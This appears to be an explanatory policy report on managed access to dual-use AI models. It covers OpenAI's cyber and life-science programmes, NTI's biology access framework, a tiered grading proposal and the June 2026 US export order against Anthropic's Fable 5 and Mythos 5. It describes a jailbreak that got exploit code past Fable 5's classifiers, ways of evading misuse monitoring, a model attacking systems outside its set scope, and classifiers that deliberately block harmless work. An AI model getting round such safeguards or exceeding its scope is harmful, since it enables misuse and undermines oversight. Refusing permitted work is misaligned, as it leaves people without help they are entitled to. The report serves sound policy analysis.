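In a more troubling example from OpenAI's August announcement, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request to write a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and reads data stored by the browser. Thieves use such tools to take over accounts, and in May OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards would still block. An authorised tester may have a good reason to imitate a thief, but at this level of access OpenAI relies heavily on the admission process to tell the two apart.

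### Privacy and monitoring

OpenAI cannot tell from the checks what a user will do later, so it also monitors how members use the models. This monitoring conflicts with zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of a customer's requests. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Banks, hospitals and security firms often want an exemption because their requests contain confidential material, such as descriptions of flaws that a security firm's client has not yet fixed.

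Automated filters can still examine each request as it arrives, but some misuse is visible only across several requests. A user might ask for an explanation of a flaw, then a demonstration, then help running it against another company's server. Each step could be part of an authorised test. Someone might also divide the work between accounts or keep rewording a refused request. In April, OpenAI warned that it might therefore limit zero data retention for its more permissive models.

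OpenAI may also know less about users, their systems and their purpose when they reach its models through another company's platform. On 11 August it nevertheless made both Daybreak tiers available through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), customers still have to enrol in Daybreak first. This lets OpenAI check customers before admitting them, but does not by itself help it see how they later use the models. OpenAI also forbids members to resell their access or build it into products for customers, which would let people use the models without passing any check. Companies that want to serve outside customers must go through a separate partner programme.

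On 19 August, OpenAI proposed a technical compromise called Private Safety Processing, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer keeps the requests and answers on infrastructure it controls, while automated systems search related interactions for signs of misuse. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but cannot read the content. The customer can investigate the alert and share evidence if it wants to appeal.

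Anthropic was initially stricter, requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach and plans to let companies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

GPT-6 Cyber customers who use zero data retention must now use Private Safety Processing. It protects honest customers' secrets well, but it makes ambiguous alerts harder to judge. An alert about exploit writing could describe a crime or routine work at a security firm, and OpenAI would need the content to tell which. A dishonest customer has no reason to share it. To investigate severe risks, OpenAI can still withdraw zero data retention for a particular customer and model after written notice, and its staff may then read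 flagged content.

### How objective are the criteria?

In April, OpenAI said it would use "clear, objective criteria", such as know-your-customer (KYC) checks and identity verification, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. It wanted to automate more of these decisions over time, and thought it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

Applicants can find out in advance whether they are old enough, have the right plan and own an accepted security key. This was an advantage over Glasswing, which had no public application route for most organisations in its first months. But meeting these requirements only makes someone eligible to be considered. OpenAI also weighs "risk considerations", the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. It publishes no scale for any of these, and two reviewers could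 easily disagree about the last.

OpenAI's April action plan makes it clearer that the company is choosing who receives the best defences first. The plan bases the tiers on trust, "mission need" and defensive impact. It gives priority to companies that can protect thousands or millions of others, and it starts with the finance industry. These are sensible ways to distribute a limited resource, and they resemble Anthropic's reasons for choosing Glasswing members.

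Rejected applicants can do little to challenge the result. Some can try the identity check again, but OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it. The programme therefore has clear rules for applying, but not for who is accepted. Its highest level of access, where a few selected customers use GPT-6 Cyber, has come to resemble the invitation scheme that OpenAI criticised in April. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction when it opened its Mythos models to applications in October.

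### Legitimate users who are left out

Identity checks favour people with the right documents and circumstances. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, but OpenAI's guidance to applicants does not name them. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the security-key standard, OpenAI was also tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions during the summer. Skilled researchers cannot join if they are under 18 or lack a paid plan. People whose employer manages their account cannot turn on the required security settings and must rely on the employer to apply.

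In May, an approved individual could use OpenAI's newest general model, GPT-5.5, with fewer refusals, and OpenAI expected access to broaden as its checks improved. By late November, Blue no longer reduced refusals on the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals could not apply for Red. Independent researchers can still use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, so the programme remains useful to them. But the best tools now go to approved organisations, even though a freelance researcher may be just as skilled and trustworthy as a company's employee.

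Volunteers who maintain open-source software are especially exposed. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model gives defenders a useful head start, but objects that it mainly protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts. The open-source projects those companies depend on cannot afford them. Maintainers may then receive many reports from other people's AI tools without equally good tools to deal with them.

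OpenAI's answer is to help many of these defenders in other ways. By April it had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. It planned to reach small hospitals, schools and water utilities through security vendors and other intermediaries. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Such help is probably more useful than direct access for a small hospital with no security staff, but it does less for an independent expert who needs the model itself.

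### Misuse by verified users

Verifying a person's identity shows whom to hold responsible, but not what that person intends. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), when it launched the pilot. In its company application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

Physical keys make it much harder for a criminal to take over a verified member's account with a fake login page, but they don't stop a member who was dishonest from the start or an employee who later turns against their company. For these cases, OpenAI relies on legal promises, monitoring, and comparing suspicious activity with intelligence about known attackers. It can then demand a new login, move the user to a lower tier, or remove access. Identity checks probably also deter some people, because they make misuse easier to trace.

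The model can also exceed its instructions, for example by attacking a different system from the one an honest tester asked it to examine. OpenAI therefore advises members to run security work in isolated environments and to let an automatic reviewer check risky actions first. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

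There is little public evidence of how well the admission checks work. In its main programme announcements from February to August, OpenAI does not report how many applications it received or rejected, or how many verified members misused the models. The refusal rates measure how models behave after admission, so they cannot show whether OpenAI admits the right people. In the autumn, the company disclosed that a technical fault in its verification process had led it to remove some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval. It did not say how many people the fault had affected or whether any of them should never have had access.

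## Managed access to AI for biology

Biology has the same dual-use problem as computer security. A model that predicts how easily a new virus spreads can help scientists develop a vaccine, but could also help someone design a more harmful variant. Many such models come from university laboratories, which rarely have the staff to vet users the way OpenAI does for its security models.

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It offers voluntary guidance to developers of biological AI tools, which it defines as models trained on biological data, such as genomes or protein structures, to make predictions or designs. Carter and Butchello propose that the checks on a user should depend on how dangerous the tool is and whether the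 user receives the whole model or only API access. They based the framework on six case studies, 15 further interviews and a workshop, and they expect developers to adapt it.

### How the NTI framework sets the checks

The developer first gives the tool a risk level from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), based on how much it could help someone cause harm. To guide this choice, the framework lists possible misuses for eight types of tool, including protein engineering and vaccine design. The level may be higher if the developer used new experimental data instead of public data, if the model can produce designs unlike anything known in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, but many developers cannot afford one.

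The developer then decides what to share. Code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new method. If the developer also shares the training data, anyone with enough computing power can build an equivalent model. Sharing the code and weights gives users the finished model. The framework allows lighter checks for an API, because the host can supervise how people use the model.

| Risk level | Example | Who may receive the full model | Who may use a supervised API |
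|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in experiments | Identified, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity | Identified, legitimate users with a reason for access | Identified, legitimate users |
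| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identified, legitimate users with a reason for access |

Suppose a university laboratory has built the general protein model at level 2. Anyone may use it through the laboratory's API without a check. A scientist who wants to download it must have a working email address or phone number and belong to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. The licence should allow the scientist to pass the model on only to people who meet the same standard.

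To use the API for the level 4 pathogen model, the scientist must also give stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or government ID, and show that they belong to the scientific community, perhaps through publications. To download the model, they must also document a specific project. The developer might ask for grant papers or contact a colleague who knows the plans. The licence should forbid any further sharing.

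Even these checks are lighter than those many DNA manufacturers apply when an ordered sequence resembles that of a pathogen or toxin. These manufacturers often also ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello think lighter checks are enough for software because it does not supply the physical material.

The lighter checks for APIs make sense only if someone supervises the API. Carter and Butchello suggest screening requests for dangerous pathogens, for example, but acknowledge that many such methods are underdeveloped. They do not say how much supervision is enough to justify relaxing the checks.

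The risk levels are also uncertain because no established method exists for assigning them, and most of the organisations in the case studies had little guidance when they judged their own tools. Two careful developers could therefore put similar models at levels 1 and 2, so anyone could download one while access to the other would be restricted.

### Access for scientists with fewer resources

A downloadable model is of little use to a scientist who lacks a powerful computer or doesn't know how to install it. Carter and Butchello therefore argue that a supervised API can widen access as well as restrict it. The host supplies the computing power and can offer a simple interface, and some APIs also let users fine-tune a model with their own data. Google DeepMind offers both forms of access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a version of it online, while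 academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights.

This argument is strong for scientists who only need a model's predictions, but weaker for those who want to check how the model works, reproduce a result exactly or build a new model from it. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept such work as a legitimate reason for fuller access. Many journals and funders also require scientists to publish their data and tools. One US national laboratory kept its epidemic model closed, ran it for government agencies on request and briefed them on the results, but it found few journals willing to publish its work.

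Running an API also costs money. Smaller organisations in the case studies worried about hosting costs, legal fees and staff time, while national laboratories already had the computers and procedures they needed. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms where several developers can host their tools. Without this help, an API might only move the cost from the user to a laboratory that also cannot afford it.

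Fairness between institutions is harder to achieve. Checks for legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over new or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a little-known institute may have no publication record and an email address the reviewer does not recognise. The framework therefore lets applicants explain their affiliation in other ways. One interviewee wanted people rather than automated checks to make the decisions, and another participant stressed free or cheap access.

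Carter and Butchello also ask platforms to apply transparent criteria consistently. This is hard to combine with flexibility, because the more freely reviewers can make exceptions, the harder it is for rejected applicants to tell whether the decision reflected caution or prejudice. The framework proposes no way for them to appeal.

The choice of host can also exclude people. Interviewees warned that scientists in other countries might have difficulty using a platform run by the US government. Some scientists may avoid identifying themselves because they fear their research interests will lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

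### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI runs a managed access programme for GPT-Rosalind, a family of language models with extra training for the life sciences. The models can review research, analyse genetic data and plan experiments. OpenAI launched them on 16 April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States, and the first users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three conditions: applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight to prevent misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment.

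According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company relies mainly on controlled access, including this vetting, to prevent harm from the June version. It trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though the model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Unlike with its more widely available models, OpenAI did not use automated monitors to block potentially unsafe answers in real time. It looks for signs of misuse and can restrict or withdraw access.

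OpenAI's approach is almost the reverse of NTI's. Carter and Butchello relax the checks on users when a host supervises the model, while OpenAI vets customers strictly and then intervenes less in their work. This suits researchers whose legitimate questions would often trigger a filter, but it makes a mistaken approval more dangerous. OpenAI reviews the organisation, which then decides which employees may use the model and is responsible for guarding against their misuse of it. NTI's checks focus more directly on the individual scientist.

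GPT-Rosalind was only slightly more capable than the general-purpose GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, the June version scored 63.2% on a test of laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The gains were smaller in medicinal chemistry (27.5% against 25.1%) and genomics (21.6% against 20.4%). For many customers, fewer refusals were probably at least as valuable as the extra skill.

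OpenAI widened access in several steps. On 29 May it admitted vetted developers and US government partners working on defence against biological threats, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. In June it opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide, and in September it ended the research preview. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for academic laboratories on 15 October.

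By November, the programme had two tiers, Discovery and Research, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and it uses the 5.5 model with stricter monitoring. Research is for more advanced biology and includes a version of the 5.5 model with different safeguards. A limited set of organisations in the Research tier can also use the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation approved for Discovery needs another review to enter Research.

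Companies and institutions apply under an Enterprise or Business agreement. They must verify the organisation and explain their research and intended use. An owner or administrator must then accept the terms before OpenAI activates access. API access requires separate approval and covers internal work only, so a customer can't build the model into a product for others. At US universities without an Enterprise agreement, the head of a laboratory can apply for the academic plan. The plan includes free seats but no API access, and approval does not extend to the rest of the university.

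These rules exclude many of the people NTI worries about. OpenAI does not describe a way for scientists without an eligible organisation to get access, and university laboratories outside the United States cannot use the academic plan. OpenAI offers everyone a free add-on that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. The add-on helps with routine research but does not give users the more permissive model.

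### When general models can do the same work

Restricting a specialist tool is useful only while people cannot easily get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July 2026) that general models may increasingly be able to approximate parts of a restricted tool by drawing on public research and software. The brief adds that these models could also help people without specialist training use tools that are already open.

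The brief presents this as a risk and does not measure how close general models have come. But general models can already do some specialist work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, reports that GPT-6 models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Protein engineering is one of the eight types of tool in NTI's framework. The experiments do not show that GPT-6 can replace a particular restricted tool, but they make the Forum's concern much less speculative.

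A developer who restricts access to a specialist biology tool also has to consider what general models can do. If a widely available model offers the same dangerous ability, strict checks on the specialist tool still burden honest scientists but prevent less harm. The developer would need to review the tool's risk level as general models improve, even if the tool stays the same. Simply removing the checks would be a poor response, since the specialist tool may remain more accurate or easier to use. The general model also needs safeguards for that ability.

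Some of NTI's interviewees thought an API with basic user checks could keep general models and other automated programs from using a restricted tool. These checks would not help if a general model could do the same work without the tool. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may bypass safeguards built into individual tools. It calls for coordinated protection across general models, the software that runs agents, the biological tools and the computers that host them, with human review for riskier work.

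It also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA. Manufacturers can check an order for dangerous sequences no matter which model the customer used, so screening does not depend on controlling every tool. Screening is imperfect, and the Forum expects that manufacturers will need to update their methods as AI design improves.

### A proposal to grade all AI systems

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a September 2026 proposal from the SAFE AI Foundation, would apply one grading scheme to specialist and general systems alike. It has three tiers:

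- **AI for Learning** covers small, deliberately limited systems for education. Anyone may use them anonymously, and developers may publish their weights.
- **AI for Exploration** covers more capable systems for research and business. Registration, identity checks and limits on use become stricter as capability rises.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations may use them, with full records of use and no public download of the weights.

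A regulator or independent body would grade each system on its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. Each grade points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

An agent might score 2 for capability but 3 for autonomy because it can act for long periods without approval. The 3 would place it in the frontier tier, whatever its other scores. This rule partly addresses the Forum's concern, since a developer could not keep a general model with dangerous biological abilities in a lower tier merely by offering it for education.

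The proposal leaves most of the boundaries between its three tiers undefined. It suggests judging capability by training compute, benchmarks and tests of dangerous abilities, but sets no thresholds. It offers a five-level scale for autonomy, but specifies only that the top two levels "push" a system toward the frontier tier. The rules on intended use are more definite. A system offered for research belongs at least in the middle tier, and one offered for operational use in a high-consequence field such as biological design belongs in the frontier tier. But the middle tier allows both open and restricted weights, with no rule for choosing between them. A regulator therefore could not tell whether NTI's harmless protein-interaction model, if offered for research, should remain open to everyone.

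The proposal measures the breadth of access from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone) and sets an upper limit, *B*, for each system. *B* must not rise as capability, autonomy or possible consequences increase, and must not fall as the safety indicator improves. Countless rules meet these conditions, and the proposal does not choose one. Its graphs are illustrative and not based on measurements. The safety indicator covers both the evidence that a system is safe and the system's intended use. Better evidence should widen access and a more dangerous use should narrow it, but the proposal does not explain how to combine the two in one number.

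Nobody has yet tested the scheme, and the proposal does not assign a tier to any existing model, so there is no evidence on whether independent reviewers would reach the same decisions. The scheme would also need regulators in different countries to cooperate, and according to the proposal, some developers would still publish powerful models.

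## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

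### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to any model.

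Fable 5's safeguards rely largely on automated filters called classifiers. These block clearly harmful requests, such as asking for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as asking for flaws in a program. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" in case the classifiers misjudge something. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate honest users. The launch version also limited help with biological research and, more controversially, gave weaker answers about how to build powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

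### Nineteen days offline

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report, and the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026). It disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that evening and left older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, running. Ten days earlier, in Executive Order 14409, President Trump had asked agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release.

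The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first, on 26 June, to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but its users were few, known to Anthropic and based in the United States. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

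In return, Anthropic accepted several conditions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved US organisations would be able to use Mythos 5. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed:

- Government partners will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
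- Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- Anthropic will provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- Anthropic will help the government and other companies develop a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The company also trained a new classifier to stop the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging work more often. Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before.

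Commerce often explains export restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it negotiated this agreement in private. The Atlantic Council criticises this because it gives other companies no guidance. They cannot tell which of Anthropic's promises, if any, they would have to match to get a similar ban lifted.

### How export law reached an API

The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods as well as "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use controlled items. Commerce applied them to Anthropic's models in three steps:

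1. It relied on the idea of a deemed export. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an employee who is an Indian citizen, the law treats this as an export to India, even though nothing has left the building. The rule does not apply to employees who are US citizens or permanent residents.
2. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. BIS usually creates a new control by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. With this kind of letter, it can privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement takes effect at once.
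3. It required a licence both for sending either model abroad and for releasing it to a foreign national in the United States. Anthropic had no licence, so it had to stop.

Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those earlier letters concerned particular buyers who might be involved in weapons programmes, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered almost everyone who was not American.

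The legal basis became clearer on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Commerce applied the ban to citizens of every foreign country, and did not explain which military-intelligence use it feared. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

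It is also doubtful that someone who sends a prompt to a model and reads the answer has received an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things Commerce might try to control: the weights, dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But API users never receive them, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. An output could count as controlled technology if, for example, it contained information necessary for building attack software, but Commerce's letter restricts the two models and does not mention particular outputs.

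That left Commerce with the broadest theory, that access itself is an export. But BIS explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though a skilled programmer can reconstruct source code from them.

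The House of Representatives also acted as if existing law had a gap when it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The act would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein called the legal framework for the order plausible the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which analyses the letter's text, calls the theory that access is a release "a considerable stretch". The essay's assessment is better informed and more persuasive. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

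### From foreign nationals to everyone

A nationality rule is very hard to apply to a service with hundreds of millions of users. People typically open an account with an email address and do not have to state their nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because users can easily disguise their location. Such a block would also have missed foreign nationals living in the United States, whom the deemed-export rule covers.

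Business customers made the problem harder. A company might connect Fable 5 to an internal tool that employees of many nationalities use, and Anthropic would see the tool's requests but not which employee made them. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such indirect connections, including software that automatically switches to the newest model.

Identity checks like those OpenAI uses for its security models would only partly help. A driving licence can confirm someone's name without showing their citizenship or permanent residency. Even perfect checks would not stop an American from forwarding the model's answers to someone abroad. The government's list of approved US organisations for Mythos 5 was much easier to apply, but a list could not work for a product meant for the general public.

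The shutdown also showed foreign governments how quickly their citizens and companies could lose access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that this will encourage Europe to build its own frontier models and other countries to rely more on open-weight ones, including those from China. If so, a repeat of the order could weaken American control over who uses advanced AI, because nobody can switch off a model that users have downloaded.

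### The AI Diffusion rule

The US government had earlier tried a more conventional way to control models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which added the weights of advanced closed models to the list of controlled items and capped exports of AI chips to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements.

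Commerce published the Diffusion rule, which applied to all developers and gave them a chance to prepare. The rule restricted transfers of a closed model's weights but would have let foreign customers use the model through an API. The June letter was secret and applied to one company, but it covered even ordinary chatbot use. The administration had withdrawn the Diffusion rule as too burdensome, which left the control list with no entry for model weights that Commerce could use against Anthropic. The administration then imposed a much broader restriction on two models, with almost no notice.

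### How serious was the jailbreak?

A narrow jailbreak gets the model to do one specific thing that its safeguards should prevent, so an attacker must find another way past them for the next stage of an attack. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so the same method works for many tasks. A narrow jailbreak may unlock nothing dangerous if the classifiers were blocking a harmless task as part of their safety margin. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and classifies every jailbreak reported for Fable 5 by 30 June as minor.

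The government considered the danger much greater. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. The Atlantic Council says an unnamed senior official told Politico that the White House had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

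Anthropic gave a very different account on the evening of the shutdown, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AISI and other testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic objected that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would, as a general standard, stop nearly all new releases.

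Eighteen days later, Anthropic disclosed the exploit code, which its first statement had not mentioned. But it had also tested older models on the same tasks, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models.

Most outside security experts who commented publicly agreed that the finding was not unusually dangerous. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that other models already had the same ability. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that such information helps defenders far more than attackers. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department itself, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic, the only source for their judgement, says they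 agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

Others had less sympathy for Anthropic, which had spent months describing its Mythos models as too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless 2026) makes a stronger case for the government, arguing that when officials fear a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical question afterwards.

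This is a reasonable argument for a short pause, because one demonstration may not show how far a jailbreak extends. It is a weaker argument for a ban that lasted more than two weeks, and it does not explain why the order applied only to foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. On the available evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the particular finding. The government disclosed no specific threat, and it could easily have checked whether older models produced the same results. But Anthropic concedes that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would give a government better reason to act.

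The two sides had no shared measure for deciding when that point had come. After the dispute, Anthropic began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could obtain it

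Amazon's finding would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests are right. A common score would help officials compare cases, although the companies drafting it have a commercial interest in keeping their models available. The proposal also leaves open how high a score should be before the government blocks a model.

### A power without standards

Rozenshtein describes the order as a "standardless export letter". Commerce had published no threshold for suspending a model and had not explained why it chose Anthropic. The company had no hearing before it had to comply. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

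That choice looked suspicious because the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that a court had struck down that designation by September. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. The conflict does not prove that Commerce acted to punish Anthropic, since Amazon's report gave it a real security concern to consider. But without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the order was motivated by security or politics.

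Anthropic objected to the procedure and evidence behind the order, not to the power itself. Earlier in June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted that authority to depend on outside assessments and to include protection against political favouritism.

The First Amendment may also limit what the government can do, depending on whether software counts as speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A district court ruled that the program's source code was expression. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that the appeals court distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which instructs a machine. They conclude that the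 First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The case is not binding precedent, however, and the question remains open.

Restricting an API differs from restricting weights because the text people create with a model is probably protected speech. Even so, Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing system for both open release and API access if it had suitable procedural safeguards. The June letter had few such safeguards. Mark and Scher also argue that agencies would need new legislation to run such a system, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of major economic and political importance.

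### Three bills for blocking a model

House members introduced two bills on the subject on 23 July, within six weeks of the order: the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Anthropic circulated a third bill among lawmakers, and Politico published the text on 16 October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describe its contents.

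| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| On what evidence | At first, a preliminary decision that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk; later, a written finding with facts and reasons | A decision that a serious incident has already occurred | A detailed case that the model presents a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe |
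| Court review | After a final order; earlier only for constitutional claims | In a federal appeals court, on a petition within 60 days | Before any block, with no deference to Commerce |
| Status | In House committee since 23 July | In the House since 23 July | Discussion draft; in October, Anthropic promised to revise part of it |

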